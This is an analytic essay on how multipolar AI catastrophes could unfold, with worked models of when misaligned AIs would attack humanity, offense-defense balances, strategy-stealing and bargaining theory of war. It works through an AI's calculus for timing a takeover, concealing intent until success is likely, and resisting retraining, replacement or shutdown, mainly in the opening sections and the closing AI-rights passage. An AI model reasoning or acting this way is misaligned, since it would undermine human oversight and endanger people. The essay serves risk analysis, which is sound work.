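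Suppose an AI has a 4% chance of defeating humanity today, and the chance doubles every year. If it won, it would then have to fight the other AIs, and each contender, including itself, would be equally likely to win. If there are always two contenders, its overall chance is 2% now and 4% next year, so it should wait. But if the number of contenders starts at two and triples each year, its overall chance falls from 2% now to 1.3% next year and 0.9% the year after. Its best option is then to attack immediately, even though it has a 96% chance of losing to the humans. The more slowly an AI improves compared with its rivals, the more willing it will be to attack at poor odds.

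Its own developers could put it under the same pressure. *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that further training could change the AI's goal and that the company could replace the model with a better one. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 12% chance next year, but has a one-in-four chance of losing its goal or being replaced by then. Waiting would lower its overall chance of success to 9%.

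Some AIs would also misjudge their chances. Suppose forty AIs each estimate how long they need to prepare, and the right answer is ten years. If their estimates follow a bell curve around ten years, with a standard deviation of two, the lowest will typically be under six, and the AI that made it will attack first, about four years too early. With only three AIs, the lowest estimate is typically a little over eight years. Near-copies that all made the same estimate would have no such outlier.

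Humans might not get a useful warning if AIs become good at deceiving people, and at judging their own chances, before they become good at taking over. The first serious attempt would then come only when it was likely to work. An AI might also prefer not to fight. One reader of *Can the AI afford to wait* argued that AIs weaker than the rest of the world combined would have better ways than fighting to get what they want, and could use them while admitting that their values differ from ours. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the misaligned AIs offer a settlement instead of revolting at 10% odds. An AI that asked for such a deal would still be warning people, and would do much less damage than one that attacked.

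Some early attacks might also succeed. *Can the AI afford to wait* suggests that the weakest AI able to take over might still be worse than humans at many mental tasks, as long as it was far better at others. Even if each attempt has only a 4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 12% for three attempts and about 56% for twenty. So a series of failed revolts protects humanity only if people respond to the first few.

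*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that governments probably wouldn't respond well to warning shots. Its main example is the COVID pandemic. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. That possibility alone could have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but by August 2025 such research was continuing around the world with few restrictions. Similarly, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against the next one. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that people who get their news from different sources might not agree on what had happened.

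But people have sometimes reacted strongly to unfamiliar dangers. The Chernobyl disaster turned many people against nuclear power, including in countries with different reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials already wanted to do. They think a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if enough people in government were ready to propose one. They described the reaction to earlier warning signs as a collective shrug, but that was before the 2026 Hugging Face incident.

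People also have to learn the right lesson from a warning. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts, engineers who understood every part of the spacecraft could trace the probable causes and fix them. AI developers usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. In the same talk, Christiano says that a model penalized whenever it damages a server may learn not to misbehave, but he worries that it may instead learn that misbehaviour has to be big enough that nobody can punish it afterwards. Still, he thinks that if the problem is real, there is a very good chance researchers can demonstrate it fairly convincingly in the laboratory.

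Early revolts are therefore a source of hope, but only in some circumstances. They are most likely if AIs differ widely, improve gradually and can't count on their successors to share their goals, and they help only if people are willing to change course after the first failed attempt. In the river valley there may be no revolt to learn from, since every factory is doing its usual work.

### Which alignment failures are enough

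Crude failures are enough to cause the water shortage in the valley. The systems could be maximizing output because their designers forgot to account for water use. They don't have to want power or understand that they are hurting anyone. If their owners knew about the shortage and wanted the output anyway, this would be the rival-principals case instead.

A lone attack requires one system whose goal gives it a reason to overpower or kill people. Many bad goals wouldn't provide that reason. For example, an AI whose only goal was to control its own reward signal for thirty seconds would cause a small, local failure that people could study. The cascade requires many important systems to seek influence at the same time. Their goals could be completely different, but training would have to produce the same kind of flaw repeatedly.

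General arguments for misalignment support this case too, but few writers have explained at length how AIs that remain rivals would defeat humanity. Christiano covers the cascade in a few paragraphs, and much of the debate about whether it needs coordination took place in the comments. One reason for the lack of detailed accounts may be that the case is hard to tell as a story, because it may have no central villain. Christiano also warns that any precise account of the catastrophe is bound to be unlikely.

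Readers can also mistake this scenario for something milder. An article in Vox read the first part of *What failure looks like* as being about humans becoming irrelevant, and the second as being about machines good at influencing people. One reader complained that this left out the robot armies. Christiano agreed that "influence" had probably given people the wrong idea, and said controlling the military was a central example of what he meant by it.

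## How the balance of offense and defense divides the cases

An AI system that attacks humanity has to get past any AI systems that defend people. The number of systems that must go wrong therefore depends on how easy attack is compared with defense. Suppose there are fifty equally powerful systems. If each unit of resources used for attack can overcome more than 49 units used for defense, one rogue system can defeat all the others. If attack and defense are evenly matched, the attackers need 26 systems. If attackers have to be three times as strong as defenders, they need 38.

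Large groups of attackers also have to rebel at about the same time, or the other systems can defeat them one by one. Misaligned systems that do not coordinate are more dangerous when attack is easy, but when defence is easy, misaligned systems can win by force only if they unite. The water shortage in the river valley is an exception, because the factories cause it without attacking anyone.

### One failure or many

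Suppose each of the fifty systems has a 2% chance of being misaligned and willing to attack. If their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If their flaws are perfectly correlated, either all fifty are misaligned or none is, so the chance is 2%.

| Misaligned systems needed for catastrophe | Chance if flaws are independent | Chance if flaws are perfectly correlated |
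|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 2% |
| 3 | 8% | 2% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 26 (a majority) | Almost zero | 2% |

Similarity between the systems lowers the risk when attack is easy and raises it when defence is easy. In this example, similarity raises the risk when a successful attack needs four or more systems.

Real systems would probably fall in between. If five developers each supplied ten identical copies of one design, and each design had an independent 2% chance of being misaligned, the chance of at least one misaligned system would be about 10%. A misaligned majority would require at least three of the five designs to be misaligned, which has a chance of about 1 in 13,000.

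Diversity protects against a misaligned majority only if each system is more likely than not to be aligned. If each system had a 60% chance of being misaligned, fifty independent systems would have a misaligned majority about 90% of the time, compared with 60% for fifty identical ones. A pessimist about alignment might therefore prefer identical systems even if defence is easy.

The same disagreement affects how many AI projects people think there should be. In one argument for having few, each new system is like a ball drawn from an urn. If a single bad ball can ruin everything, people should draw as rarely as possible and inspect each ball carefully. Opponents reply that one good project could help all the others. It might share a reliable alignment method, or persuade other developers to change course by showing experimentally that ordinary training produces AIs that seek power. One defender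 of this reply thinks it is right about current systems but could easily become wrong once AIs can design weapons that end the world.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see a similar trade-off in making AI systems more varied. Variety could make it harder for one AI to disable all its rivals, and could give the AIs more to gain from trade. But it could also prevent engineers from using the same method to align them all.

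### A race between attack and defence

Even a powerful attack can fail if the defenders are ready in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built the lag-attack-defense model to estimate whether the first advanced AI could permanently disable a second one before the second could protect itself. The model uses four lengths of time:

- *Takeoff time* runs from an AI's creation until it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defence.
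- *Lag time* is how much later the second AI begins its takeoff.
- *Attack time* is how long the first AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- *Defense time* is how long the second AI needs to plan and carry out a defence.

Takeoff takes equally long for both AIs, so it cancels out. The first AI prevails if

attack time < lag time + defense time

For example, suppose an attack takes ten days and a defence takes four. If the second AI is three days behind, its defence is ready on day seven and it survives. If it is thirty days behind, the attack is complete on day ten, long before it can begin its defence. The second AI has to defend itself faster than the first can attack, to make up for its late start.

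Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work with probabilities. In their first example, the forecaster expects the lag to last months, the attack to take days, and the defence to take about half as long as the attack.

| Order of the three times, longest first | Probability | Does the first AI prevail? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defense | 70% | Yes |
| Lag, defense, attack | 20% | Yes |
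| Defense, attack, lag | 1% | Yes |
| Defense, lag, attack | 1% | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defense | 4% | Perhaps |
| Attack, defense, lag | 4% | Perhaps |

The first AI therefore has at least a 92% chance of winning. The last two rows are uncertain because the lag and the defence are each shorter than the attack but could together take longer.

In the second example, the forecaster assigns a bell-shaped distribution to each time. The figures could be in days, and the number after each ± is the standard deviation.

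| Lag time | Attack time | Defense time | Chance that the first AI prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | Almost 100% |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | About 0.3% |

In the second row, the second AI is ready after 18 days on average, 12 days before the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect lags to shrink as more developers compete and the gaps between their systems fill in. Sudden jumps in capability could make lags longer.

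If the first AI disables every rival, the world becomes unipolar and none of the three cases applies. They can arise only if the lag is short enough, or defence is quick enough, for several systems to survive.

### What the model assumes

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list eight assumptions behind the simple version of the model:

1. The first AI can attack but not defend, and the second can defend but not attack.
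2. Each acts as soon as it can.
3. Both know which of them is first.
4. There are only two AIs.
5. An attack always succeeds against an AI that has not completed its defence, and always fails against one that has.
6. There is only one round.
7. Neither AI knows what the other has chosen to do.
8. They can't avoid the conflict by bargaining.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four assumptions. Once the first AI can choose whether to attack, its decision depends on what it would lose by failing. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. With a 92% chance of winning, attacking is worth 96 on average, so it attacks. If failure would bring severe retaliation that it values at −500, attacking is worth only 52 and peace is better. They conclude that the first AI would almost always attack unless failure carried a substantial penalty.

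An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because a rival might strike while it is still preparing its own attack. Having more rivals also strengthens the case for defense. If the leader had an independent 92% chance of defeating each of 49 rivals, its chance of defeating them all would be under 2%. The real chance could be higher, since one method might work against many similar systems, or lower, since the leader would have to divide its resources among many attacks.

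### When humans are the defenders

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that their model fits a conflict between AIs and humans. Humans don't have a takeoff, so the lag has no natural meaning for them. The model also relies on the idea, taken from cybersecurity, that one successful attack can destroy an opponent and one successful defence can give permanent protection. They expect an attempt to disempower humanity to look much more like a conventional war, and suggest using existing economic models of conflict instead.

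One advantage for humans is that they can start preparing before their attacker exists. If a defence takes three years to build and people start two and a half years before an AI can plan an attack, they are exposed for six months. Starting six months earlier would have avoided that exposure. But they have to guess correctly which attack to prepare for.

Aligned AIs could prepare much faster, though the need to consult people might slow them down. If an attack takes ten days, a defense takes eight, and the lag is one day, the defenders are ready a day early. If officials take another three days to approve the plan, the defenders are two days late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that alignment might make a system slightly less capable, and that the model can account for this by giving each AI its own attack and defense times.

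### How investment changes the balance

The opening calculation with fifty systems assumed that attack and defence keep the same relative strength however much each side invests. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance often changes as both sides invest more. In their main models, this helps attackers at first and defenders later.

One of the models concerns flaws in software. A *zero day* is a flaw that developers and users don't know about, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds and fixes *D*. If each side finds flaws at random, the expected number left for the attacker to exploit is

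*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

For a program with ten flaws, this gives the following results when both sides work equally hard.

| Flaws found by each side | Expected zero days for the attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more to exploit. With enough effort, the defender finds nearly every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

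The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, that the two sides find flaws independently, and that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws until none remain. If AI tools led both sides to the same flaws, the defender would benefit, because the attacker cannot use a flaw that the defender has also found. Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-run effect of automation to be ambiguous, but thought that in the long run it would favour defenders if their tools could find most flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

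An attacker who needs only one flaw is hard to stop even when the defender finds most of them. If each side finds nine of ten flaws, the defender has missed one, and there is a 90% chance that the attacker has found it. If an attack could disable a whole power grid through one flaw, defenders would have to find almost every flaw before they were much safer.

Ground invasions should follow a similar pattern. When both sides have few troops, an attacker can concentrate its forces at a weak point, but as both sides add troops, the defender becomes able to guard the whole front. France's Maginot Line of fortifications did not cover the border with Belgium, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the defenders would plausibly have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

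Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping the missile it targets. If one side fires ten missiles and the other fires ten interceptors, two missiles get through on average. With a hundred of each, twenty get through. The defenders can't easily form a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might come closer to forming a wall, since they can hover, coordinate their movements and fight several attackers in turn.

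If AI makes both attack and defence easier, the number of systems needed for a catastrophe could change over time. One rogue system might be enough while defences still have many gaps, but not after defenders have closed nearly all of them. The transition would be especially dangerous if misaligned systems appeared early in it.

### Can aligned AIs copy misaligned ones?

Defenders might also protect humanity's position by gaining influence as fast as a misaligned AI does. In 2019 Christiano described the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which says that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an equivalent one. The name comes from an argument in game theory that in some symmetric games, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and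 then use that strategy too.

Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can copy the AI's strategy, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so humans keep about 99% of the total. Christiano specified that this influence should be *flexible*, meaning people can decide later how to use it, because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

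Under this assumption, one misaligned system out of fifty equal ones would end up with about 2% of the influence. Copying seems easiest when the misaligned AI is making money, since an aligned AI could run the same kind of business and pay the profits to its owner.

Christiano discussed many ways the assumption could fail. He considered the alignment problem the most important. If people can build very capable AIs but not aligned ones, they can't copy a strategy that relies on having a very capable AI. Several of his other exceptions would matter even if engineers had solved alignment:

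- Humans need food and a healthy environment. An AI that doesn't could threaten to release a plague, although machines also depend on infrastructure that humans could attack.
- An aligned AI that takes its goals from a person can be led astray by someone who manipulates that person.
- An AI with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. People who want the world to survive can't copy that threat.
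- AIs whose goals are easy to write down might find it easier to combine their efforts than humans do.
- An AI might devote everything it has to future influence while humans devote only a tenth of what they have. Its share could then rise from 1% to about 9%.

Christiano thought the assumption was still a plausible default, and that looking for exceptions was a useful way to find problems worth solving. Some critics think the same exceptions show that the assumption is more or less false. They point out that humans are bad at coordinating, have to obey laws and customs, and often don't know what they are trying to achieve.

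The assumption is more convincing for economic competition than for destruction. An aligned AI can copy a profitable factory, but it gains nothing by copying a plague that kills the people it serves. It has to stop the plague, and whether it can depends on the offense-defense balance.

### Evidence from cybersecurity

Recent work on cybersecurity suggests that AI may help some defenders and leave others much worse off. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on organizations that are slow to adopt new technology. A shortage of skilled people has limited the number of attacks, and AI that does their work could remove that limit. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders gain only if they increase their own efforts too. In the ten-flaw example, suppose each side starts by finding three flaws, which gives the attacker 2.1 zero days on average. If AI lets the attacker find nine while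 the defender still finds three, the average rises to 6.3.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists built-in advantages on each side. Attackers need only one success, and they choose when and whom to strike. But defenders outnumber attackers, attacks take time, and an attacker must get through every layer of protection. AI could weaken some of the defenders' advantages. For example, an attacker who could run thousands of copies of a system would no longer be outnumbered. A misaligned AI that already manages a company's network might not have to break in.

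Faster attacks would not necessarily speed up a whole campaign by the same proportion. The same paper describes cyber conflict as moving at network speed at the tactical level but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels. A takeover that required physical factories or the cooperation of human officials could take much longer than the first break-in.

Long before the latest AI systems, researchers disagreed about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyber conflict. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) argues that three factors undermine any advantage for attackers, and supports this with a cost-benefit analysis of Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center accepts that defenders are unlikely to find every flaw in a complex system before attackers do. But it adds that good organization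 can help defenders, for instance when software makers check for common errors before release.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* distinguishes five scales, from the security of a particular system to the balance across all of cyberspace. A well-run bank might keep attackers out even if attackers have the advantage overall. The weakest organizations matter most if an AI could use them to gain money and computing power, or if they run services that everyone depends on.

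This work mostly concerns people who attack computer systems, sometimes with AI. Large-scale theft or disruption would still fall far short of disempowering humanity, so even clear evidence that attackers were winning would settle only part of the argument.

### Evidence from biology

Biology might allow a much smaller group of attackers to threaten human survival. People who expect attack to be easier than defence often point out that humans die easily and can't be restored from a backup, as an AI might be. They add that an attacker might not need to kill everyone, because a believable threat could be enough to gain control. But some of them accept that killing all of humanity with current technology would be hard.

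Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work, but their approach suggests how to compare defenses against them. If defenders relied only on vaccines, an attacker could keep designing diseases that existing vaccines didn't cover. Clean indoor air and good protective masks could work against many airborne diseases, including new ones. If enough people had this protection, defenders might cover most of the ways a disease could spread. The balance would then depend heavily on whether defenders bought the equipment before an attack and whether people could keep producing food while using it.

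### Building defences first

*You Don't Understand the Offense Defense Balance Pt 1* gives one reason why it seems promising to build defensive technology before dangerous technology arrives. Engineers usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and fixing whatever goes wrong, but they can't safely do this with a misaligned superintelligence or a potentially catastrophic biotechnology.

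However, the essay rejects the idea that there is an offense-defense balance at all. Garfinkel and Dafoe also think it is often better to speak of "an" offense-defense balance than "the" balance, because the balance depends on who is fighting, how, and for what. For example, a program that finds software flaws protects a hospital that runs it first and fixes the flaws, but an attacker who runs it first can use it to break in. Giving defenders early access could therefore matter as much as designing tools for defense.

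Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, propose protecting computer networks, public health and physical infrastructure separately, alongside AI safety and policy measures. They consider two kinds of takeover. In one, AI spreads gradually through important systems and then launches a coordinated attack. In the other, an AI that has not yet been deployed quickly exploits existing weaknesses.

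They favour several layers of defence, so that one layer can catch what another misses. If four layers each stop 80% of attacks independently, only 0.16% get past all four. But protection in one field doesn't make up for weakness in another. As *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* points out, an attacker may need to win in only one field, if winning there is enough for takeover. If defences in each of three such fields have an independent 95% chance of holding, the chance that all three hold is about 86%. Otto and SammyDMartin conclude that the balance remains uncertain, and that many AI systems could pose an existential threat even if engineers solved alignment.

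### Which balance favours which case

The rival-principals case also depends on how much a side gains by striking first, which Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish from how easy it is to attack. Two countries might each be able to destroy the other's cities but not its hidden missiles. Attack is then easy, but striking first brings little benefit because the victim can still retaliate. If AI made it possible to find and disable the missiles, each side would have a reason to attack before the other did. Garfinkel and Dafoe also note that some scholars expect easy attack to encourage preventive wars, while others think it can sometimes make peace more stable.

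| Balance | Coordinated case | Uncoordinated case | Rival-principals case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack is easy** | Misaligned AIs have less need for allies, since a few could win | One misaligned system may be enough; similar systems reduce the risk | Either side can do enormous damage, and each has more reason to fear the other |
| **Defence is easy** | The AIs need a large alliance; similar systems increase the risk when misalignment is rare | Separate attacks usually fail, but harm that adds up can continue | Conquest is difficult, but competition can still push humans out of decisions |
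| **Attack is easy in only one field, such as biology** | A small group with access to that field could succeed | One system with access could be enough | Each side may try to deter the other by threatening to use the same weapon |
| **The first strike can disarm the victim** | Secret preparation is valuable, and so is betraying allies first | A misaligned system may attack before others are ready | Each side has a reason to strike early, even if both would prefer peace |
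| **The first strike cannot disarm the victim** | The alliance has to survive a longer fight | Surviving systems can help people respond | The threat of retaliation can discourage both sides from attacking |

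## War between powers served by aligned AIs

In the story of the strait, each government's AI systems obey it and so serve only its own side. A system that serves its government well ought to know that the government doesn't want a war that kills most of its own people, but two governments can come close to such a war even when neither wants it. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article by Torges for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization, gives the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, although both governments would have regarded total nuclear war as a moral catastrophe. Torges thinks both would probably have preferred complete surrender to such a war. Both wanted to avoid it, but each wanted the other to give way. The crisis happened without AI, so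 whether a similar war would count as an AI catastrophe is a separate question.

### Why rational leaders fight

War destroys things that both sides could have kept. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why leaders who understand this don't avoid the destruction by agreeing in advance on roughly the outcome that fighting would produce. Some leaders are irrational, and others leave soldiers and citizens to suffer the harm. Fearon asked whether rational leaders acting for their whole country could still end up at war.

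In his model, two sides dispute a prize, and the winner of a war takes all of it. Let the prize be worth 100, give side A a 0.6 chance of winning, and let war cost each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are the costs of war as fractions of the prize, A's share can lie anywhere between

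*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

Fearon calls this the *bargaining range*. It exists however unequal the sides are, because a weaker side will settle for less. It also widens as war becomes more destructive. If each side lost 30 instead of 10 by fighting, the range would stretch from 30 to 90. Anyone who argues that the rival-principals case could lead to war therefore has to explain how two well-advised governments could fail to agree on a settlement within this range, even though deadlier weapons widen it.

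The model assumes that the sides can divide the prize, and that neither would rather gamble on getting all or nothing than accept a share worth as much as the gamble would yield on average. Fearon thought few leaders had preferred such gambles, with Hitler as a possible exception.

Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fight. One side may be unable to trust the other to keep a bargain, or the sides may hide information they would need to find one. He thought disputes over things that nobody can divide were a weaker explanation. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

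### When one side is about to grow stronger

Now let A's chance of winning rise to 0.9 before the sides have divided the prize.

| | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| **A's chance of winning** | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **Value of war to A** | 50 | 80 |
| **Value of war to B** | 30 | 0 |
| **A's share in a deal that beats war** | 50 to 70 | 80 to 100 |

B can expect at most 20 if it waits, but 30 if it fights now, so it attacks even though it will probably lose. A would promise B a share of 40, because keeping 60 in peace is better for A than a war worth 50. But once A is stronger, it could break the promise and demand at least 80, and B knows this. Fearon concludes that the inability to make a binding promise, rather than the growth in power itself, causes preventive wars.

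A could avoid the war by immediately giving B something that A couldn't take back. If B received 35 of the prize in goods that it used up before the shift, it would do better than by fighting, and A could keep the other 65. B would have no reason to fight for the rest later, since it would win only 6.5 on average and lose 10 in the fighting. Land would work poorly because A could take it back later.

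Such payments take time, so a sudden shift in power is more likely to lead to war than a slow one. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* cites a later argument by Fearon that rational states may be able to avoid war during a gradual shift by bargaining. AI could make shifts abrupt. New abilities sometimes appear suddenly as developers train larger models, and AI that speeds up AI research could turn a small lead into a large one within months.

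The most dangerous shift would leave one side unable to retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might reveal the positions of nuclear submarines, find mobile missile launchers, or improve missile defence enough to block a counterattack. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Fearon doubts this, arguing that states could use countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. But even an unfounded fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

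A lead in AI might also bring less military power than its owner hopes. *Against racing to AGI* points out that very advanced AI might easily defeat today's AI but not a rival that is only slightly behind. Keeping a large lead would be difficult, because a determined state could steal the leading model. On one five-level scale of cybersecurity, only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, and most observers put AI companies at level two or three. Poor security is usually a danger, but here it could prevent the kind of shift in power that starts a war.

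AI could also address the problem by making promises binding. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* suggests that AI could help states monitor arms control agreements and commit themselves to keeping them. If A could give B an unbreakable guarantee of 40, neither side would want to fight. The two governments might let a jointly designed system enforce the treaty, as Consensus-1 was supposed to do in *AI 2027*. But B would have to trust a system that A had helped to build, and the arrangement would have to be working before the shift.

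### Secrets and bluffs

The bargaining range can also disappear because the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B puts its own at 0.7. A will then refuse anything below 50 and B anything below 60, so no split of 100 can satisfy both. With these costs, a deal is impossible whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1.2.

Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would reach the same estimate of how a war would go, so if they disagree, at least one side must know something that the other doesn't. That side could reveal what it knows, but a weak government would also claim to have a secret weapon if that got it a better deal, so the claim proves little. Proving it may destroy the advantage. For example, a government that reveals the software flaw it plans to exploit gives its enemy the chance to fix it.

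AI could make this problem much worse, because inspectors can count planes and missiles but have no comparable way to measure what an AI can do. Both sides could expect to win if a government entered a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its networks, a possibility that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* raises.

Better forecasting would help if the governments were misreading evidence they both had. An AI might be less prone to wishful thinking than a general. But two excellent forecasters who hold different secrets can still disagree. According to Torges, separately trained systems may also disagree because they start with different assumptions about how other agents behave. One system might consider its own threat believable while the other takes it for a bluff. Even long experience of each other might not correct this, since the same behaviour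 often fits several explanations.

Inspections reduce secrecy directly. If they lowered B's estimate of its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5, the two sides' combined minimum demands would fall from 110 to 90, and a deal would be possible again. The two sides' estimates wouldn't have to match exactly.

### Stakes that seem impossible to divide

Some disputes have no obvious halfway point. Before the Franco-Prussian War, the immediate dispute was over which prince would become king of Spain, a position the two candidates could not easily share. Fearon accepts that such disputes could cause a war between rational states, but he doubts that they often do, because states can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions on something else. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Lotteries can also settle such disputes, and Mafia bosses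 have used them to allocate construction contracts.

A lottery would work in the example too. If the sides drew lots and gave A a 60% chance of taking the whole prize, the draw would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is 10 more for each than war. But the loser might fight instead of handing over the prize. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem rather than a separate explanation for war.

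Being first to build superintelligence could seem like a prize that can't be shared, as the Spanish throne did, especially if governments believe that the winner will rule the world. They could still divide the benefits by building one system together. Each would need to be sure that the other couldn't take sole control of it, so this also depends on whether they can make binding promises.

### Would aligned AIs negotiate a peace?

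An aligned AI has good reason to look for a deal, because war is bad for its principal. It could compare thousands of draft treaties and find trades that tired diplomats would miss, and it would have no pride to protect. If wars happened mainly because negotiators failed to think of an acceptable deal, such AIs could prevent most of them.

Torges doubts that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could have been sure of preventing the Cuban missile crisis. In the worked example, both sides prefer many possible deals to war, but A wants the one that gives it 69 and B wants the one that leaves A with 51. A more skilful negotiator can get more for its principal, but its skill doesn't make the principal willing to accept less.

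The AIs might also refuse deals that are better than war. If A's system rejects any share below 65 and B's rejects any deal that gives A more than 55, they will fight, although they could have agreed if only one of them had set such a limit. Refusing such deals can be useful, because an AI that accepts anything slightly better than war will be offered no more than that. According to Torges, AIs could acquire this habit in training, copy it from humans, or get it from overseers who want to commit to a tough position before the other side does.

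Human experiments suggest how this could happen. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets any if the other refuses. Torges cites research in which the average offer among Western university students was usually 42–48%, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Other studies found that people cooperated less with people from other cultures than with people from their own. Torges treats this as weak evidence, since people may just distrust strangers.

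If the AIs tried to agree on a standard of fairness before discussing the prize, they would have the same dispute over the standard, because any standard favours one side. Torges acknowledges that sufficiently reasonable systems might find principles both could accept, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such systems. The AIs could also fight a limited war and then resume negotiating, unless their weapons or commitments were so extreme that nothing was left to negotiate.

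Agreement can be easier when people don't yet know which arrangement would favour them, because they have less to fight over and mostly want to avoid disaster. Torges therefore thinks AI developers are better placed to solve the problem than their more intelligent successors. They could train their systems in compatible ways or build a single system together. This is easier when one developer is clearly ahead, because the other can adapt to the leader's choice. In a close race, both have to choose without knowing what the other will do.

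Governments could also tell their AIs to accept any deal much better than war. But a government that did this alone, and let its rival find out, would invite a very low offer.

### Handing over the decision to fight

AI could also give people less time to change their minds. *Against racing to AGI* warns that faster military decisions would leave leaders less time to call each other on a hotline. It also describes how swarms of autonomous drones could do a lot of damage without clearly crossing a line that would justify nuclear retaliation, and how the victim could eventually feel it had to threaten force.

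Several governments have given assurances that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk* doubts that every nuclear power would honor such an assurance, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch. A weaker state that was losing ground might find automation attractive, because its enemy couldn't hope that a human would decide against launching. But there would also be no human to stop a launch triggered by a false alarm.

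Delegating decisions to AI could make them more rational, though language models have tended to escalate in some simulated crises. Rationality might also not be enough to prevent war. The strategist Kenneth Payne has argued that in the Cuban Missile Crisis, an AI programmed to assume that its opponents were rational might have made mistakes that American and Soviet officials avoided. An adversary could also deceive an obedient AI into giving terrible advice to the side it serves.

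### The same theory applied to AIs and humans

Goldstein uses Fearon's model to ask whether humans would fight AIs whose goals conflicted with theirs. Humans would struggle to estimate the AIs' strength, and some officials might assume that AIs could never be more than docile servants. Such an official would be certain that humans would win, and in the worked example, a side certain of victory would refuse any share below 90.

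The AIs would probably be growing stronger, which gives humans a motive for preventive war. Some compromises would also change the balance of power. An AI that let humans install an off-switch would be less able to resist their next demand, so it might prefer to fight rather than accept one.

Goldstein adds that wars often stay limited because both sides recognize the same stopping points, such as a coastline or the first use of nuclear weapons. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, which would make it hard to agree on what to spare. Two human governments would find this easier because they would still have cities and civilians to protect even if AI planned every battle, though they have fewer familiar limits for attacks on computer networks.

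*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes the conflict between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma that current law makes worse. The law treats an AI as its owner's property. If the AI's goals match the owner's by 40% and a replacement's would match by 80%, the owner has a strong reason to switch the AI off. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and threatening to punish it would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be shut down.

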